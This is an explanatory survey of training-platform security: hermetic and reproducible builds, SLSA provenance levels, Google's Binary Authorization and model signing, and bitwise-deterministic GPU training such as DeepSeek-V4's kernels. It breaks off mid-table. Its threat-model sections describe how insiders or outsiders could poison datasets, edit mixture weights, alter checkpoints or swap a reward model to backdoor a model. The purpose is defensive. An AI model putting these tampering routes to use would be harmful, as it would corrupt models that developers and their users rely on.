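# Security of AI training platforms: isolation, hermetic builds and reproducible training on accelerators

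## Builds, training runs and who could tamper with them

A machine-learning model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. In a training run, a program reads a dataset, adjusts the weights step by step and writes out the result after days or weeks of work on accelerators, which are chips specialised for this arithmetic, such as GPUs and TPUs. Part of securing a training platform is making sure that the finished weights came from the data, code and settings the developer chose. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting the weights, because they cannot be read like a program, so the evidence has to come from the process that produced them.

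Engineers who ship ordinary software have worked on the same problem for longer. A build turns their source code into the file that users run. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes malware that intruders ran in early 2020 on a build server at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The malware waited for compilation to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds signed the resulting program and sent it to customers as a normal update. Source review does not help against this kind of attack, because the backdoor is in the shipped program but not in the stored source.

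The term "build" covers more than compilation. *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, defines a build as any transformation of input artifacts into output artifacts, where an artifact is any piece of data. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), explicitly counts datasets and AI models as artifacts. By that definition, a training run is a build that turns data, code, settings and perhaps an earlier model into a set of weights.

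### Hermetic, deterministic, reproducible

A hermetic build can read only its declared inputs. The strictest wording comes from an early draft of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public standard for build security. Under its *Requirements*, a build had to declare every step, source and dependency up front, using references that could not later point to something else, and then run without network access. Engineers enforce such rules with a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, write or contact. A hermetic build system, as Bazel describes it, also downloads its own copy of the compiler, at a chosen version, instead of using the one already on the machine.

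A deterministic build produces identical bits each time it runs in the same configuration. A reproducible build also does so for other people. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* gives the standard test, which is that "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies" of the output given the same source code, build environment and instructions.

Writers in the field often run these terms together. Bazel's definition has a hermetic system always return the same output, whereas VirtusLab's *Hermeticity & Sandboxing* treats undeclared inputs and unstable output as separate failures. The separation is worth keeping, because a build can easily have one property and lack another:

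- Hermetic but not deterministic: a sandboxed build runs several compilers in parallel, and each appends its piece to the output file when it finishes. Every input is fixed, yet the order of the pieces varies from run to run. (GPU arithmetic has a version of this trouble, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms.)
- Deterministic but not reproducible: a build writes the name of its working directory into the program. On one engineer's laptop the result never changes. A colleague with a differently named directory gets different bits.
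- Reproducible but not hermetic: Spradlin and colleagues describe a build that fetches the latest version of a dependency while it runs. Two people who build at roughly the same time get identical files.

The last case matters most for security. If an attacker has just published a malicious version of that dependency, both people get identical malicious files, so their agreement doesn't show whether the input they shared is safe. Such leaks are common, even with tools designed to prevent them. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan analysed 150 million file calls from the builds of 70 open-source projects that use Bazel, and studied 2,439 non-hermetic dependency packages.

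### Provenance and the SLSA levels

Provenance is a signed record of what went into an artifact and how and where it was built. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that it identify the output by its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes) and list the sources, dependencies, command and environment. The command is included because its settings can change a program's behaviour even when the source is untouched. For example, one GCC compiler option lets a user overwrite arbitrary symbols in a program and so change its behaviour completely.

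Provenance offers protection only if someone checks it. The verifier confirms that a trusted platform signed the provenance, that the hash in it matches the file, and that the source and settings are the expected ones. A passing check gives more assurance when the provenance is harder to forge, and the levels of SLSA's *Build* track grade that difficulty.

| Level | What it requires | What an attacker must do |
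|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Change the output; there is no record to contradict it |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Write a false record, which is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Mount a deliberate attack on the build or the signing, which may still be easy |
| 3 | A hardened platform keeps builds apart and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Exploit a vulnerability that is beyond most adversaries |

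Level 2 mainly prevents tampering after the build, and level 3 also protects the build itself. At level 3, two builds that overlap in time must not be able to alter each other's memory, a finished build must leave nothing behind that affects the next, and no build may plant false entries in a cache that another one uses. These requirements all assume that the platform is trustworthy, and SLSA explicitly excludes compromise of the build platform itself, for instance by a malicious insider, from what level 3 covers. SolarWinds was a platform compromise, and according to the standard, higher levels only make such an attack more difficult. If the Orion build server had produced provenance in 2020, the record could have listed the correct source revision even though the program was backdoored.

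Building twice is a stronger check. If two independent platforms start from the same inputs and produce the same bits, an attacker has to corrupt both in the same way. A second build of Orion elsewhere would have exposed the swapped file, provided that the build was reproducible. SLSA accepts this method but does not require it, mostly for practical reasons. The rebuilders must be truly independent, or one flaw in software they share compromises them all. The owner of closed source code must either show it to outsiders or maintain several separate build systems in-house, which the standard calls "likely prohibitively expensive". Spradlin and colleagues add that builds take minutes or hours while a decision to deploy often has to take milliseconds, and Google relies on a single trusted build service for its internal software. The cost objection is much stronger for a training run that lasts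 weeks.

Version 0.1 of SLSA had a fourth level, which required hermetic builds and, unless the producer could justify an exception, reproducible ones. Version 1.0, released in 2023, deferred that level because the maintainers expected the hermetic requirement to change in ways that would break adopters' work, and preferred to publish a smaller, stable standard first. The current version, 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), does not restore the requirement. It adds a separate track for source code and mentions hermetic builds only among the ideas that "may or may not" form part of a future level 4. A build can therefore reach the highest level available and still download files from the internet as it runs, and the record of those files only has to be complete on a "best effort" basis. According to the specification, this is because a ban on network access would force substantial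 changes to the platform and to every individual build.

### The path of a training job

A training job passes through a good deal of machinery, and nearly all of it could change the result.

An attacker with write access to the dataset store can overwrite training examples, and one without it can plant examples on web pages that a crawler will later collect. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group, also points to the mixture weights, which set the proportions in which a run draws on its sources. A run might take 80 per cent of its data from high-confidence text, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums. An attacker who edits these weights changes what the model learns without altering any documents.

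The scheduler then assigns the job to machines and specifies the code, settings and saved model they start from. It belongs to the control plane, the set of services that schedule jobs, hold credentials and change running workloads. Whoever controls the scheduler can alter any of these instructions, or stop a run and restart it. In SLSA's model, the control plane also writes the provenance, so the same intruder might make that record match the altered job.

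The machines then load a container image, a bundle of the training code and the libraries it needs. In one example from the Coalition for Secure AI, a compromised Python package in the image could silently modify the training data. Precompiled binaries for accelerators may also hide altered code that reviewers of the source would not see. In its guidance, the coalition singles out platforms that let developers bring local, unreviewed changes into a production run as a significant insider threat.

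An ordinary container uses the host's operating-system kernel, so an administrator of the host can read and rewrite the container's files and memory, including batches of data on their way to the GPU. The driver, the privileged software through which programs use the GPU, also sits below the container. It loads GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation such as a matrix multiplication, and an altered driver could substitute a different kernel. Since the driver is normally part of the host, a hash of the container image does not cover it. By the strict definition, a GPU job that doesn't declare its driver version is not hermetic, even if it pins everything else.

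A GPU runs firmware, software stored in the hardware that operates below the operating system, and malicious firmware could falsify results. The GPU's memory holds the weights during training, so a flipped bit there can change a weight directly. Large runs split the work across many GPUs, which exchange and add up their gradients (the computed corrections to the weights) at each step. A network card or switch that altered the gradients in transit would change the correction that every GPU applies.

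Finally, the job writes checkpoints, saved states it can resume from, to another store. Long runs often crash and resume, so these files are inputs as well as outputs. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how a malicious insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force a restart, so that the run continues from the altered weights. It recommends that developers sign each checkpoint and verify the signature before resuming.

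Datasets, container images and checkpoints are files, so a hash taken at the right moment will reveal any later change. The host, driver, GPU and network are harder to check because they handle data as it is processed or transferred, and may leave no altered file to compare. Two remedies are repeating the computation and using attestation, a hardware-signed record of the software and configuration a machine loaded. SLSA uses "attestation" more loosely, for any authenticated statement about an artifact, but from here on it means only the hardware kind. Attestation can show that a machine started with the expected driver, but not, by itself, that the driver has no exploitable flaw. A draft Build Environment track of SLSA would require build machines that support hardware attestation, though its requirements may still change significantly.

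### The possible attackers

An outsider starts with no access but can plant data on the public web, compromise a software package the training run depends on, or steal an employee's credentials. The platform cannot easily tell an outsider with stolen credentials from the employee, so Spradlin and colleagues treat malicious insiders and attackers who impersonate employees as one problem.

On a shared cloud, another customer may have a job on the same machine. SLSA assumes that customers can run arbitrary code inside their own builds, so protecting one customer's training run from another depends entirely on how well the platform isolates their jobs. A single flaw in a container system or driver may be enough to break that isolation.

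An insider at the developer has legitimate access to some of the code, data or checkpoints. Mandatory review by a second person makes abuse considerably harder, but it does not protect against two people who collude or an outsider who has taken over two accounts.

The cloud operator is in a stronger position than any of these. Under SLSA's profile, a platform administrator can run arbitrary code on the platform, read and modify network traffic, log in to build environments and obtain the control plane's cryptographic secrets, including the key that signs the provenance. SLSA level 3 does not cover this attacker. A company that owns its cluster has the same problem, because its own administrators hold the same powers.

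The last party that could tamper with a build or training run is the hardware supplier, which makes the GPU, its firmware and usually the driver. SLSA counts hardware as part of the platform that a user must trust, but its list of adversaries includes administrators and not hardware suppliers. Attestation is weakest against the supplier because the supplier also builds the component that signs the report.

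Any of these people might want to steal a model instead of changing it. Security engineers use "integrity" for protection against secret changes and "confidentiality" for protection against theft. One can fail without the other, since a thief who copies the weights leaves the original intact, and a model that anyone may download can still carry a backdoor. The subject here is integrity, as it is for SLSA's build levels and for Chaudhuri and colleagues, who set confidentiality aside. Theft is discussed only where the access that lets someone copy weights would also let them write new ones.

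## Google's attempt to treat training as a software build

By 2024 Google had spent about ten years trying to stop its own employees, or anyone using their accounts, from tampering with the software it runs. Its main tool is Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which checks programs before they start on Borg, the system that manages Google's production clusters. In an April 2024 white paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues try to extend the same protection to models and acknowledge where training does not fit this approach.

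### How Binary Authorization for Borg works

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes BAB, a system designed to prevent anyone acting alone from changing what runs in production. An engineer submits a change to a central source repository, where at least one other engineer must approve it. A build system similar to Bazel compiles the code in a locked-down environment that the engineer cannot reach, and signs the provenance. The program then goes into a container image, and Borg runs it as a job under a service identity, which is an account for an application rather than a person. The job can read only the data that its service identity is allowed to read.

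At deployment, BAB compares each new job with a policy that the service's owners wrote. The default policy requires code that Google can trace to readable source in a defined part of the repository, and a configuration that went through the same review as the code. If the job passes, Borg's central controller gives it the cryptographic credentials that prove its identity to other services. A job that fails the check gets no credentials and does not start, even if the person who submitted it had permission to deploy.

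Suppose an engineer wants a service to copy user records to a private account. They can compile a modified version on their own workstation, but it will have no provenance from the approved builder. They can try changing a command-line flag instead, but flags count as configuration and need review. Loosening the policy is a code change, so a second person has to review that too.

Google lets engineers override the check in an emergency if they give a justification. BAB then logs the job and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Services without sensitive data may run under looser policies. Google also admits that it often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. The check also depends on the people who run the build system and BAB, both of which Google says it controls tightly. Google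 (2019) presented the system as a defence against insiders that also keeps production uniform, and in 2021 the company released the system's principles to other organisations as SLSA.

Machine-learning code is one of the exceptions. Google writes that the code's "iterative development" is poorly suited to human review before deployment and that other controls compensate, but it does not say what those controls are.

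Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Google was adopting a signed record for each model that ties it to the service account that trained it. By checking models against the expected signing keys, the company would notice if an insider overwrote the weights after training. Protecting the training run itself requires the higher SLSA levels, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call particularly challenging for models because training is "long, resource-intensive, and difficult to sandbox".

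### Why training makes an awkward build

A hosted build service compiles a program by following a script, and the provenance can identify that script by its hash. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, training often consists of ad hoc steps that nobody records in a central configuration. An engineer might see the error rate jump overnight, go back to the previous day's checkpoint, lower the learning rate and carry on. The finished weights depend on each of these decisions, but there is no script that a reviewer could have approved beforehand or that someone else could run to repeat them.

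Training also crosses several systems. Google found BAB easier to adopt because most of its teams already shared one repository, one build system and one way of deploying, whereas a model may pass through separate systems for data cleaning, pretraining and fine-tuning, each with its own framework and logs. A build service can attest only to what happens inside it. The dataset or checkpoint sits in storage between two systems, and unless the second verifies a signature from the first, anyone who can write to that storage can swap the file, even though each system's records of its own work remain accurate.

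Accelerators cause trouble for the sandbox. A compiler needs a processor, some memory and a set of files, so a build service can cut it off from nearly everything else. A training program has to send commands to a GPU through the driver on the host. The sandbox therefore needs an opening to privileged software outside it, and whatever that software does becomes part of the computation. (The opening can also have security flaws of its own.)

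A developer who finds a bug in a compiled program can easily fix the source and rebuild. Restarting a training run can waste weeks of accelerator time, so many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a running process. A check at the start of the run misses these additions. BAB could approve a container and its configuration, and the provenance written then would be correct, but days later somebody could feed the run a dataset that appears in neither the container nor the configuration. BAB re-examines running jobs at least once a day, but it compares them with their current policies, and Google does not describe it as inspecting what a process has loaded since it began. To cover sideloading, a platform would have to treat every injection as a deployment, with its own approval and entry in the record.

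Datasets have much weaker version control than code. A commit hash identifies a program's exact source, but people often clean, copy and extend datasets without giving the result a new version number, so two runs that record the same dataset name may have read different bytes. Human review after every transformation is too expensive or infeasible. Some datasets arrive as stable snapshots, which a developer can sign like any other file. Others, such as anonymised search logs, grow as a live system adds records, and Chaudhuri and colleagues think these may need a more specialised approach.

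How finely to record data was also still undecided. Storing a dataset's address takes almost no space or effort, but the contents at that address can change. A cryptographic structure over every example could be used to check whether a particular document was in the training set, but it would require more storage and effort. At the time, Google's data provenance recorded where data came from but could not yet show whether anyone had tampered with it.

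### The inputs of one pipeline

An invented pipeline shows how these obstacles combine. It cleans a web crawl, pretrains a language model on the result, and then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever scored well. The developer declares these inputs:

- Data cleaning: the hash of the crawl snapshot, the filtering code at a fixed commit and the filter's thresholds.
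- Pretraining: the cleaned dataset, the mixture weights, the container image, the training code, the settings and the seed for random numbers.
- Reinforcement learning: the pretrained checkpoint, the set of tasks, the training code and its settings.

By the standards of most software projects this is a thorough list. Several other things can still affect the weights.

| Undeclared input | How it gets in | How the developer could declare it |
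|---|---|---|
| Packages installed at start-up | A start-up script requests a library without a version, and the package index supplies that day's release | Put the library in the image, or fix its version and hash |
| GPU kernels compiled or tuned on the machine | The framework compiles kernels for the GPU it finds, times several variants and keeps the fastest | Save the compiled kernels and tuning choices, then reuse them |
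| Driver version | The host supplies the driver, and an administrator updates it between two restarts | Record the version at each start and stop on a mismatch |
| Streamed data | The data loader reads from a source that keeps changing | Read from a frozen snapshot, or hash every batch |
| Reward model | The job sends answers to a scoring service, and another team updates the service midway | Request the reward model by hash |
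| Outside tools | The model searches the web or runs code on other servers during its tasks | Store every reply |

Kernel tuning is the least obvious of these. It chooses between kernel variants by timing them, and the timings depend on what else the machine is doing, so two runs on identical hardware can select different variants. If those variants add numbers in different orders, the results differ slightly, and the difference carries into every later step.

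Reinforcement learning is the least hermetic stage, because it creates its training data as it goes. An attacker who can update the reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers, can change what the first model learns without touching the training job, its code or any dataset. Human raters have similar influence, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want provenance to cover their work because a malicious rater could encourage wrong answers. Storing the replies from outside tools fills a gap in the record, but it may not make the run repeatable. A second run can use the stored replies only as long as the model makes exactly the same requests, which requires deterministic computation.

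### Pinning PyTorch and CUDA

Build tools can fix part of this list in advance, but only the software that a training job uses. For example, Bazel can build JAX, a numerical framework from Google, from fixed inputs, but it is not involved once JAX starts to train a model.

CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, is the difficult piece. It comes with cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. Much of this software is proprietary and arrives already compiled. Google's machine-learning projects used to build against whatever copy the engineer had installed. The code change *Introduce hermetic CUDA in Google ML projects*, which touched 127 files, made Bazel download CUDA and cuDNN itself. A project names an exact version, such as CUDA 12.8.0, and everyone who builds it gets that version. OpenXLA, the project that maintains the XLA compiler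 used by JAX, now lists the old method as deprecated in its *Hermetic CUDA, CUDNN, NCCL and NVSHMEM overview*.

*Hermetic Toolchains for ML*, from google-ml-infra, promises that its Bazel rules will give identical results on any developer's machine. The same developers' *Hermetic CUDA, CUDNN, NCCL and NVSHMEM overview* claims only "more reproducible builds". The weaker claim is easier to defend because of the GPU driver, which has a user-mode part that programs call and a kernel-mode part that runs inside the operating system with full privileges. By default, Bazel uses the copies of both that it finds on the machine. An optional setting makes it download the user-mode part, but the kernel-mode part still comes from the host.

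PyTorch, the other widely used framework, can be harder to pin. PyTorch/XLA connects it to TPUs, and the build that PyTorch documents for PyTorch/XLA fixes XLA to one commit but takes PyTorch itself from a local folder. The developer has to build PyTorch there first and ideally install it on the system.

Nix, a package manager that builds each package in a sandbox from declared inputs, goes further. *CUDA*, the Nixpkgs manual for its CUDA packages, describes package sets in which PyTorch and all the libraries it depends on use the same CUDA release. The maintainers take NVIDIA's files from manifests NVIDIA publishes, and a fixed hash ensures that everyone has the same file. The hash doesn't prove that the file matches its source code, because nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild it. A backdoor inserted at NVIDIA would therefore reach every user with the correct hash.

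The licence also makes pinning take more time and computing resources. Nix's public cache does not normally carry NVIDIA's proprietary packages or the versions of PyTorch that depend on them, so users must compile PyTorch themselves. According to Flox's *CUDA catalog and cache*, these builds often run out of memory or disk space even on large machines, and Flox estimates elsewhere that building a full machine-learning stack could take days. Flox distributes prebuilt copies by agreement with NVIDIA, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. Using its copies saves time, but users must then trust Flox as well. Users can also repackage the prebuilt PyTorch files from the public Python index, but a contributor to the NixOS forum thread *Pytorch with cuda support* considers these files less reliable than the version that Nix builds.

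The driver is a problem for Nix as well. NVIDIA offers a compatibility driver that programs might link to directly, but in the forum post *RE: "What does CUDA team do (now)?"* the Nix maintainers report that it has undeclared dependencies and undocumented constraints, so they can only try combinations and see what works. NixOS, an operating system built with Nix, avoids much of this because its user declares the driver version along with the rest of the machine, so "there are no unknowns", as a contributor writes in *On nixpkgs and the "AI"*. This suits a company that runs its own hosts, but a customer who rents containers on someone else's hosts gets the operator's driver.

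An administrator can allow Nix builds to use a GPU inside the sandbox, as BSC, a supercomputing centre in Barcelona, does on its machines. But Nixpkgs also provides a way to run GPU tests outside the sandbox. This is partly for tests whose network access is "difficult or impossible to sandbox" and partly for tests whose output changes from run to run, and a large training job has both traits.

### Recording what a run read

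A platform that cannot stop undeclared inputs can at least try to record them. Chaudhuri and colleagues first ask that every model and dataset have a unique identifier and that nobody change a version after its creation. They then compare three ways to collect provenance, mainly on coverage and effort. The column on forgery is instead inferred from where each record originates.

| Method | Coverage | Who could forge the record | Main cost |
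|---|---|---|---|
| Logging inside the libraries that load data and save checkpoints | Only reads and writes that go through those libraries | Anyone who controls the training code | Adapting every library and route |
| Harvesting the infrastructure's own file-access logs | All file accesses, but in low-level terms | Someone with control over the storage or logging systems | Matching log entries to datasets and models |
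| An execution sandbox that enforces a list of inputs and outputs | Everything that enters or leaves the sandbox | Someone who controls the platform or escapes the sandbox | Requiring every team to run its jobs there |

Library logging is the easiest method to start with, but the weakest against an attacker. The logging code runs in the same process as the training code, so a malicious researcher can read a file without going through the library, or alter a log entry before it leaves the process. Library logging is still useful for finding honest mistakes.

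File-access logs are harder to falsify, because the storage system writes them and the job's owner normally has no access to that system. But they can be hard to interpret. A log may show that a job read forty thousand numbered fragments, and somebody has to work out that these made up one version of one dataset. The logs would also miss any reply from a reward model or a web search that came over the network and was never saved as a file.

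Of the three methods, only the sandbox blocks an input that is missing from the list. The other two reveal it afterwards, perhaps when weeks of computing have gone into the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the sandbox the ideal, but they also consider full sandboxing of training "difficult and costly", and Google was exploring log harvesting to reduce the burden.

### A trainer that the researcher does not control

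A high SLSA level requires a complete provenance record, and the program that generates it must run in an environment that the person who starts the job does not control. If code in a researcher's own container trained the model, wrote the record and signed it with a key stored in that container, the researcher could train on a poisoned dataset and name a clean one in the record. The signature would still be valid, because it would prove only that the researcher had signed the record.

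The white paper proposes reusable trainers as the remedy. For example, a platform team could maintain a standard training program, and researchers would supply a dataset, a model design and settings. The platform would then record those choices and sign the result with a key that no researcher can access. Shared builders like this already exist for ordinary software, but they rarely have to support accelerators.

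This could slow research, because people who develop training methods change the training code constantly, and Google already finds such code unsuited to review before deployment. A trainer that accepts only settings may be too rigid for them. One that accepts arbitrary code has to isolate that code from the signing key, on a machine where the code also interacts with the GPU driver. Even then, the trainer would sign an accurate record of a malicious dataset, so somebody still has to check the inputs. The platform's administrators could also still forge the record. Some newer designs reduce the trust placed in administrators by using trusted execution environments to attest to each pipeline step.

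### Provenance for small models, signatures for large ones

Google published its first tools before the white paper. In a 2023 announcement, it argued that SLSA needed no special extension for machine learning, since a training process is a build and training data is a dependency. It recommended existing build services for models that need no GPU or TPU. *SLSA for Models*, a set of public examples, trains such a model on CIFAR10, a collection of very small images, using GitHub's build service or the build tool Tekton on Google's cloud, and generates provenance for the saved file. As of April 2025, the project still left accelerators and runs of several hours to future work. The examples show that the provenance format can describe a model, but they hardly encounter the obstacles in the white paper, because a short scripted job on an ordinary machine with a fixed dataset is already close to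 a normal build.

Model signing has spread faster. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, hosts a library for signing models, and Google announced its first stable version with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. A model usually consists of several files, including weights, configuration and the tokenizer that splits text into units. The library hashes all the files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so a user can check the whole set at once. By default it uses Sigstore, a free service that records each signature in a public log and gives the signer a short-lived certificate tied to an existing account, so developers don't have to guard a long-term key.

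NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that, since March 2025, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs them just before publication, and details of the training configuration are optional. Google tried something similar on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model with the uploader's identity at upload. The model's author doesn't have to do anything, but the signature covers only what happens after the upload. In the same case study, Mihai Maruseac, who co-wrote the white paper, recommends that developers sign a model when they train it and verify it at every use.

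In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It therefore wants models signed as early as possible and again at publication. It sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs its models as plain files. At the second, it links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from. At the third, it adds structured claims about the training that software can check against a policy. In September 2025, support for signed provenance in the OpenSSF library was still planned for future releases.

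The library can also sign every checkpoint, which would expose an altered one before a run resumes from it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer this for long jobs on shared machines, but they left it off by default because signing such large files can delay the run.

### Hashing large files on the GPU

Most of that delay comes from hashing. A common type of hash function processes a file block by block, feeding each result into the next, so it cannot split a single file across many processors. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on a CPU. Saving the same model took 34 seconds. Their system moves the hashing to the GPU, where the weights already are.

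It mainly uses a Merkle tree to hash the model's weights. The GPU splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any weight changes that final hash. The fastest version reads the weights in place and needs only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, whose weights take up about 8,600 megabytes.

This version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the processor. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, a common hash function for which modern processors have special instructions. The comparison also favours the GPU somewhat, because the baseline hashed the model sequentially on a machine with 64 cores. CoSAI recommends hashing a large model's files in parallel, and the largest files in portions, which would narrow the gap without a GPU. Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL, and their code runs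 only on NVIDIA's chips. Systems with TPUs still have to hash on the host's processor.

For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi use a lattice hash, which hashes each example separately and adds up the results. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the check still works after the training program has shuffled the data. With small batches of text, authentication took 76 per cent of the data-loading time on the processor and 5 per cent on the GPU. The total is complete only when the program has processed the whole dataset, so the check detects an altered example only after the model has trained on it. The system also assumes that the user's machine is secure and that any tampering happened before the data reached GPU memory.

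### What a signature leaves open

Faster hashing speeds up signing without changing what a signature proves. A valid signature shows that the files are the ones a particular person or service signed. It does not show which data the training run read, whether somebody sideloaded code into it, or whether it resumed from a genuine checkpoint. SolarWinds signed its backdoored program, and the signature was valid. Google says signing guarantees that users can trust a model only if the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised".

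CoSAI separates three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the hash of a model and the identity of whoever vouches for it. A provenance claim adds that the model came from a certain process with certain inputs. A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a benchmark. Provenance and property claims are more informative than a bare hash, but users still have to trust whoever signed them. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that signer less in future, though they may already be using the model by then.

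## Getting the same result twice on one cluster: DeepSeek-V4 and Megatron Core

Repeating all or part of a training run and comparing the results is one way to check that an honest run produced the weights, which a signature cannot show. The comparison is useful only if an untampered repeat gives the same bits. On GPUs it often doesn't, even with identical code, data and random seed, because the seed fixes random choices, such as the order of the training examples, but not the order in which thousands of processors add up their results. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, therefore treats seeded runs, which are easy to arrange, as a separate goal from bitwise-deterministic ones.

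### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. Between 2^24 and 2^25 the format has only the even whole numbers, so the processor has to round any odd result. Adding 1 twice to 2^24 then gives an answer that depends on the brackets:

- (2^24 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216. The first sum should be 16,777,217, which lies halfway between two available numbers. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is 16,777,216. The second addition starts from the same number and loses its 1 in the same way.
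- 2^24 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218. The two small numbers make 2 before they meet the large one, and the format can store the result exactly.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change the sum, even though each individual addition is repeatable. Shorter formats lose small numbers sooner when they are added to larger ones. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, has eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 gives 256.

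### Where training changes the order

A GPU divides its work among a hundred or more streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which run in parallel. Much of the variation between runs comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to other tokens. During the backward pass, several SMs each compute part of the same gradient. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fast method of combining these parts, atomic addition. Each SM adds its part to the total in memory as soon as it finishes, and the hardware only ensures that no addition overwrites another. The order of the additions therefore depends on which SMs finish first, which can change from run to run.

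Matrix multiplication has a similar problem. Each entry in the result is a long sum, and if there are too few entries to occupy all the SMs, a library may use split-K, which divides each sum into pieces and gives them to different SMs. Even if the pieces are always added in the same order, changing the number of pieces changes how the terms are grouped. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, note that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, chooses its method from the matrices' dimensions using an unpublished rule. Adding examples to a batch, the group that a GPU processes together, can therefore change the result for an example that was already in it.

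Kernel tuning can also pick different variants from run to run. Yang and colleagues point out that a tuner may search hundreds of variants with no way to identify which ones give bit-identical results. If a program arrives without finished machine code, the driver compiles it on loading, so a driver update can also change the arithmetic of an unchanged program.

Large runs also add numbers across GPUs. According to *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), how NVIDIA's NCCL library combines them depends on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. Suppose a run adds 2^24, 1, 1 and 1 in 32-bit floating point. One GPU working from left to right loses every 1 to rounding and gets 16,777,216. Two GPUs that take two numbers each get 2^24 and 2, which add up to 16,777,218. (The format can't represent the true sum, 16,777,219.) The result is repeatable as long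 as the layout stays the same, but a run that crashes and resumes on fewer GPUs may produce different bits than it would have on the original layout.

### How small differences grow

Two runs may first differ only in the last digit of one gradient. The training program uses that gradient to adjust a weight, and the next step computes all its gradients from the slightly different weights. Some models also make all-or-nothing choices that magnify the difference. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that a tiny change in probability can make the router select entirely different experts.

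Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, compared a faulty training run at ByteDance on about a thousand GPUs with a corrected one. At step 3,080 the two runs had the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. At step 3,081 they differed by about 0.00001. A timing bug in one kernel had corrupted a few rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers, on a single GPU. The next forward pass read those rows and spread the error to other GPUs. By the time the loss visibly diverged, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers. Expert developers had spent five days on repeated experiments without finding the cause.

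Rounding alone can also lead to a different model. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which two runs of the same configuration, with differences no larger than rounding error, produced meaningfully different models. Lower-precision number formats make the problem worse. When Rhyner and colleagues split an 8-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in BF16.

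If two runs can produce different hashes without tampering, nobody can tell from a mismatch whether an attacker or a rounding error caused it. Accepting small differences is a poor solution. Zhou and colleagues observe that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in one part of a model and a sign of a serious bug in another, so any single tolerance will hide some real faults. An attacker could also keep each change below the tolerance.

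### How DeepSeek-V4 fixed the order

Google had shown by 2022 that a large run could avoid these differences. Zhou and colleagues describe how Google's engineers constrained the hardware and software for PaLM, a language model, so that resuming from any checkpoint gave identical bits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since done similar work for a much larger model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens.

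DeepSeek wanted its kernels to be batch-invariant as well as deterministic. A batch-invariant kernel produces bitwise-identical output for a token regardless of the token's position in the batch or what else the batch contains. A deterministic kernel produces identical output every time it runs on the same batch, but it can still fail to be batch-invariant if it uses a different method for larger batches. Later papers credit the idea of batch-invariant kernels to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post about why chatbots give varying answers even when they always choose the most likely token.

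| Operation | What could change the order | DeepSeek's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, forward pass | The GPU splits one sequence among several SMs to balance the load | Two kernels that always add in the same order |
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS varies its method with the batch, and split-K varies the grouping | DeepSeek's own library, DeepGEMM, mostly without split-K |
| Attention, backward pass | SMs add to one gradient by atomic addition | A separate buffer for each SM, then one sum in a fixed order |
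| Expert layers, backward pass | SMs on different GPUs compete for positions in a shared buffer | A token order set in advance, and separate buffers for different senders |
| A small multiplication with 24 outputs | Split-K is necessary for speed at small batch sizes | Each piece stored separately, then a second kernel that adds them in a fixed order |

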